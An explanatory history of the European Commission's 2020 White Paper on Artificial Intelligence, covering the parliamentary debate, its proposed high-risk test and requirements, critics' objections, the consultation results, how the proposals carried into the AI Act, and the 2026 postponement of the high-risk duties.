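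In the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2020), Petra De Sutter, the committee's chair, asked how the Commission would protect shoppers from prices adjusted to their estimated purchasing power, and who would be liable when an automated product caused harm. Breton replied that consumer law and the GDPR already covered a good deal. He described the white paper as a kind of targeted consultation, to be followed by action in the fourth quarter, and closed by saying it was too early to regulate AI applications heavily. This fell short of the pledged bill in a hundred days, but none of the speakers for the political groups challenged him on the pledge or mentioned the facial recognition ban.

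They disagreed mainly about how much law to make and how soon. Dita Charanzová, for the liberal Renew Europe group, warned against "over-legislating too quickly" and wanted rules proportionate to risk, since an algorithm running a power grid carries different risks from one in a video game. Alexandra Geese, for the Greens, wanted legislation against discrimination and supervisors with wide powers to inspect systems. She argued that because women earn less, a system trained on pay data will perpetuate the gap unless someone corrects it. Jiří Pospíšil, from the centre-right European People's Party, said he disliked excessive EU law but thought common rules were necessary for AI, above all on liability. Virginie Joron, of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, did not want Brussels to set the risk criteria and preferred to trust French engineers.

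Patrick Breyer, another Green, argued that existing transparency guarantees applied to decisions made by machines, but that often a person formally decides after seeing a machine-calculated score that is hard to resist. A law on automated decisions could easily miss such cases, for example a recruiter who always accepts the hiring tool's ranking.

Renew Europe published its own position paper the next day. ALDE Party's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presents it as the first comprehensive AI plan from any of Parliament's groups. The paper called for investment, data infrastructure and common ethical rules at European level, with legislation "where needed", starting with mandatory measures against practices that could undermine fundamental rights. This went further than Charanzová's speech had suggested, though her principle of proportionate rules allows strict ones where the risk is high.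 Andrus Ansip, a member of the group, argued that without a common approach national governments would each pass their own rules and split the single market. Commission officials shared this worry. A late draft of the white paper warned of a "patchwork of rules" and cited a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system, according to Science|Business' *European Commission white paper will consider mandatory testing for 'high-risk' AI*.

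On 12 February Parliament adopted the committee's resolution by a show of hands, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020). The non-binding resolution called for a risk-based approach, which the Commission had favoured since at least December.

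## What the AI White Paper proposed and how people responded

On 19 February 2020, a week after Parliament's vote, the Commission published the AI White Paper. One half, the "ecosystem of excellence", is a plan for research, skills and investment, and the other, the "ecosystem of trust", outlines a future law. The Commission linked the two by arguing that a lack of trust, investment and skills was holding back the use of AI.

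### The ecosystem of excellence

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists six actions under this heading. The Commission would:

- revise its joint AI plan with national governments by the end of 2020;
- help to set up research and testing centres;
- support networks of universities offering master's degrees in AI;
- see that every country had at least one advisory hub specialising in AI, and launch a €100 million pilot fund to invest in AI and blockchain companies;
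- form a partnership with industry on AI, data and robotics;
- start an "Adopt AI programme" to help public services buy AI systems.

Most of this required money and cooperation rather than new law, and some of it depended on an EU budget for 2021–2027 that governments had not yet agreed on. The Commission kept the investment target and the comparison with North America from its 2018 strategy. But it used only the highest European and the lowest North American estimates, which reduced the gap from a factor of five or six to less than four.

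### Why existing law might not be enough

Companies that made or used AI already had to obey EU law on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and product safety. The Commission saw several weaknesses in relying on these laws. A rejected job applicant may be unable to prove discrimination if nobody can work out how the software ranked applicants. General product safety law applied to products but not to services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. The law also focused on dangers present when a product goes on sale, but a system that is updated or keeps learning can become dangerous later.

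Feedback from the trial of the expert group's assessment list gave the Commission another reason for new legislation. The Commission concluded that the law in many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability or human oversight, which the Ethics Guidelines had covered. Even so, it wrote only that new legislation on AI "may be needed".

### The test for a high-risk application

The new requirements would in principle apply only to high-risk applications. To find out whether it had one, a company would go through these steps:

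1. **Sector.** Does the application belong to a sector where significant risks are likely? The law would contain a complete list, open to periodic review. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.
2. **Use.** Is this particular use likely to create significant risks? Signs include legal or similarly serious effects on someone's rights, a danger of death, injury or significant damage, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.
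3. **Exceptions.** Is this one of the few uses that always count as high-risk, whatever the sector? The Commission named recruitment, situations affecting workers' rights, remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. It might add some uses that affect consumers' rights.

To count as high-risk, an application had to meet both the sector and the use criteria unless it fell under an exception. The hiring tool, which could have fallen outside the rules in the December draft, would now always be high-risk.

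A tool that examines scans for signs of cancer would count as high-risk under the White Paper, because healthcare is one of its high-risk sectors and a missed tumour can kill. EU rules on medical devices would still govern whatever they already covered, and the Commission wanted to build the new checks into existing ones, so the developer would not face an entirely separate regime.

The Commission gave a hospital's appointment scheduler as an example of an application that meets the sector criterion but not the use criterion, because a fault in it would "normally" be too minor to justify new rules. But a scheduler that decides which patients see a specialist first could delay urgent treatment, so it would probably be high-risk.

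An online advertising system would be excluded at the sector step, because advertising was not among the example sectors. Its effects on people would not be considered, however many it reached. Lawmakers could change that by adding advertising to the list or by using the possible exception for consumer rights. A system that chooses who sees job advertisements is harder to classify, since advertising a job is arguably part of recruitment.

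### What high-risk systems would have to do

The Commission proposed five sets of requirements for all high-risk applications:

- **Training data:** developers would need data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to prevent unlawful discrimination.
- **Records:** they would document the data, how they selected it, and how they built and tested the system. In some cases they would have to keep the data too.
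- **Information:** organisations using a system would receive a clear account of its purpose, limits and expected accuracy. People would have to know when they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.
- **Robustness and accuracy:** a system would have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attack.
- **Human oversight:** people would have to be able to supervise the system, to a degree that depended on its use.

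In the Commission's examples of human oversight, an official might have to approve every refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, while a bank could let software reject a credit card application immediately, provided a person could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button. Requiring a person to approve each decision does not fully address Patrick Breyer's worry that machine scores are hard to resist.

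The White Paper proposed that each duty fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. The developer of a hiring tool might be responsible for its training data, and the employer for how recruiters used it. Suppliers from outside the EU would have the same duties as European ones when they sold in the EU.

Under the White Paper, assessors would check a high-risk system before it went on sale, covering the requirements that could be verified in advance. They might test it, inspect its algorithms and training data, and certify it. Independent bodies designated by national governments could do this work. A developer whose system failed would have to correct it, for instance by retraining it in the EU. A system that kept learning might need repeated assessments. Public authorities could still investigate after the sale.

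For other AI systems, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label. Its requirements would be binding on any company that chose to use it.

The White Paper treated remote biometric identification separately. The term covers systems that identify people at a distance in public places by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It does not cover an airport gate that checks whether a traveller matches a passport. After dropping the temporary ban, the Commission pointed out that EU law already prohibited the use of biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions. Under the GDPR the main exception is for substantial public interest, and police forces must show strict necessity. The Commission would also apply the requirements for high-risk AI to these systems, possibly with some specific to this technology. It would open a "broad European debate" on the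 circumstances, "if any", that could justify using the technology in public places, which left room for a later ban.

### Objections to the published text

EPIC, the campaign group behind the January notice on facial recognition, noted in *EU Commission Seeks Public Comment on AI Plan* that the Commission had stopped short of endorsing a moratorium. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, published a broader attack on the day the white paper came out. In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, Kayser-Bril objected that the Commission saw AI as an opportunity with minor, correctable problems and had not considered that some systems might need to be banned.

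The objection about prohibitions was strong. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, from none for harmless systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. The European Commission mentioned this advice in the AI White Paper but proposed no bans. It generally held that new rules should be proportionate and address clearly identified problems that had feasible solutions. Kayser-Bril also complained that autonomous weapons were missing, but the Commission had excluded all military uses from the paper.

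Kayser-Bril called the high-risk definition "slightly tautological", which is fair to its general wording, since it defines high-risk applications as those with significant risks in sectors with significant risks. The list of sectors and the signs of a risky use make it less circular, though the list was unfinished. The further charge, that the Commission treated benefits as real and risks as merely "potential", is only partly right. The Commission cited research in which facial analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, but it promised "fewer breakdowns of household machinery" without citing any evidence.

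Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, told MIT Technology Review that the proposals would not apply to advertising technology or consumer privacy, where the effects can be large and the GDPR was not dealing with them. The Commission reasoned that existing law would still apply in full to anything outside the high-risk category, and that wider duties could overburden companies, especially small ones. This reasoning holds only if existing law works. If Kaltheuner was right that it did not, the sector criterion was a real flaw, because it would exclude an advertising system before anyone had looked at the harm it caused.

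Others welcomed the narrow scope. Hoffmann, writing for the Centre for European Policy, judged in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that limiting binding requirements to high-risk applications avoided the negative effects of strict regulation, but expressed a reservation about the definition.

### The consultation

The public originally had until 19 May to respond. The Commission extended the deadline to 31 May and then to 14 June, according to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020), so the consultation lasted nearly 17 weeks instead of 13.

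The Commission later described the results in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied its 2021 proposal. It counted 1,215 contributions:

| Respondents | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| All others | 305 | 25% |

Elsewhere the Commission gave a total of more than 1,250, probably because it included more than 50 position papers submitted without a completed questionnaire. The 352 business respondents were 222 companies and 130 associations, and about two in five of the companies were small or medium-sized.

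The plans for the ecosystem of excellence were popular. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) reproduces the Commission's preliminary findings, in which 90 percent of respondents rated action on skills as important or very important. The figure was 88 percent for research support, 87 percent for coordination with national governments, and 69 percent for a special focus on smaller companies.

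The European Commission reported that "a large majority" agreed that legislative gaps existed or that new legislation was needed. That majority could include both people who wanted an AI law and people who would have preferred to amend existing laws. Most respondents also explicitly favoured a risk-based approach over blanket regulation of all AI systems, but they did not necessarily accept the Commission's line between high-risk and other applications. Supporters of the German five-level system, for example, would also have favoured a risk-based approach. Several respondents warned against duplication and overregulation. Stolton reported at the deadline that the rights group Access Now had renewed its call for outright bans on certain technologies.

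Of the respondents who gave an opinion on enforcement, more than half wanted companies to assess the risks of their own high-risk systems before sale and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards. Support was particularly strong among business associations.

These percentages cannot show what Europeans, or European companies, thought about AI, because the respondents chose to take part. The Commission also counted each contribution once, whether it came from a private individual or an association speaking for hundreds of companies. The high scores for skills and research are particularly weak evidence, since respondents could call everything important without choosing between spending plans. A consultation is better at revealing arguments, practical problems and the positions of organised interests. For example, the business associations' preference for self-assessment showed officials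 where to expect resistance to independent checks.

### What survived into the AI Act proposal

The Commission had planned to propose a law in the last quarter of 2020. The independent Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed its impact assessment on 16 December and gave a negative opinion. The board approved a substantially revised version on 21 March 2021, and the Commission published the proposal in April. In the proposal's memorandum, the Commission wrote that it was delivering on von der Leyen's commitment to "put forward legislation". The AI White Paper had left out the word "legislation", and the memorandum left out her hundred-day deadline.

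| Subject | AI White Paper, February 2020 | AI Act proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk test | Listed sector and risky use, with exceptions | Safety components of certain regulated products, plus a list of specific uses |
| Main requirements | Data, records, information, robustness, human oversight | Essentially the same |
| Checks before sale | Objective assessment, possibly by independent bodies | Independent checks for safety components and remote biometric identification; developers' own checks for other listed uses |
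| Prohibited uses | None | Certain harmful manipulation, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Other systems | Voluntary label | Voluntary codes of conduct, with disclosure duties for some systems |

The requirements changed least, and the Commission traced them to the Ethics Guidelines. The checks became lighter for many systems, including hiring tools, which their developers would assess internally. Most respondents with an opinion on enforcement had wanted something close to this. It is plausible but unproven that the consultation influenced the change, since the Commission said its reasons were that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was still developing.

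The prohibitions partly met the demand for red lines, which Metzinger and Bergmann had failed to get into the guidelines. The Commission now proposed to ban social scoring, restrict police use of live facial recognition and require that people be told when they are interacting with a machine. The proposal still excluded autonomous weapons and other military systems. Kaltheuner's objection also remained largely unanswered, because the Commission left most manipulative practices aimed at adults to data protection, consumer and digital services law.

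### General-purpose models and the 2026 delay

The AI White Paper did not mention general-purpose or generative models. The omission is understandable, since ChatGPT came out almost three years later, but it exposed a limit of the high-risk test. Officials could apply the test only if they knew an application's sector and use. A large language model can help a doctor with a diagnosis and a company with its advertising, and its developer may not know in advance how customers will use it.

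The 2021 proposal had much the same limit, because the Commission again classified systems by their intended purpose. The Commission did propose a duty to disclose when realistic images, sound or video were made with AI. The Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the law regulates by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

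The AI Act became law in 2024. Its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, although neither was in the AI White Paper. The high-risk duties, which were the centre of the Commission's plan in 2020, will come last. An amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the duties would have begun to apply six days later.

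The duties for high-risk AI will now apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products, so a diagnostic tool classed as a medical device would come under the duties eight and a half years after the Commission used healthcare as its first example of a high-risk sector.

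One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, as the European Parliament reports. The postponement did not satisfy critics who thought the duties themselves were excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time.
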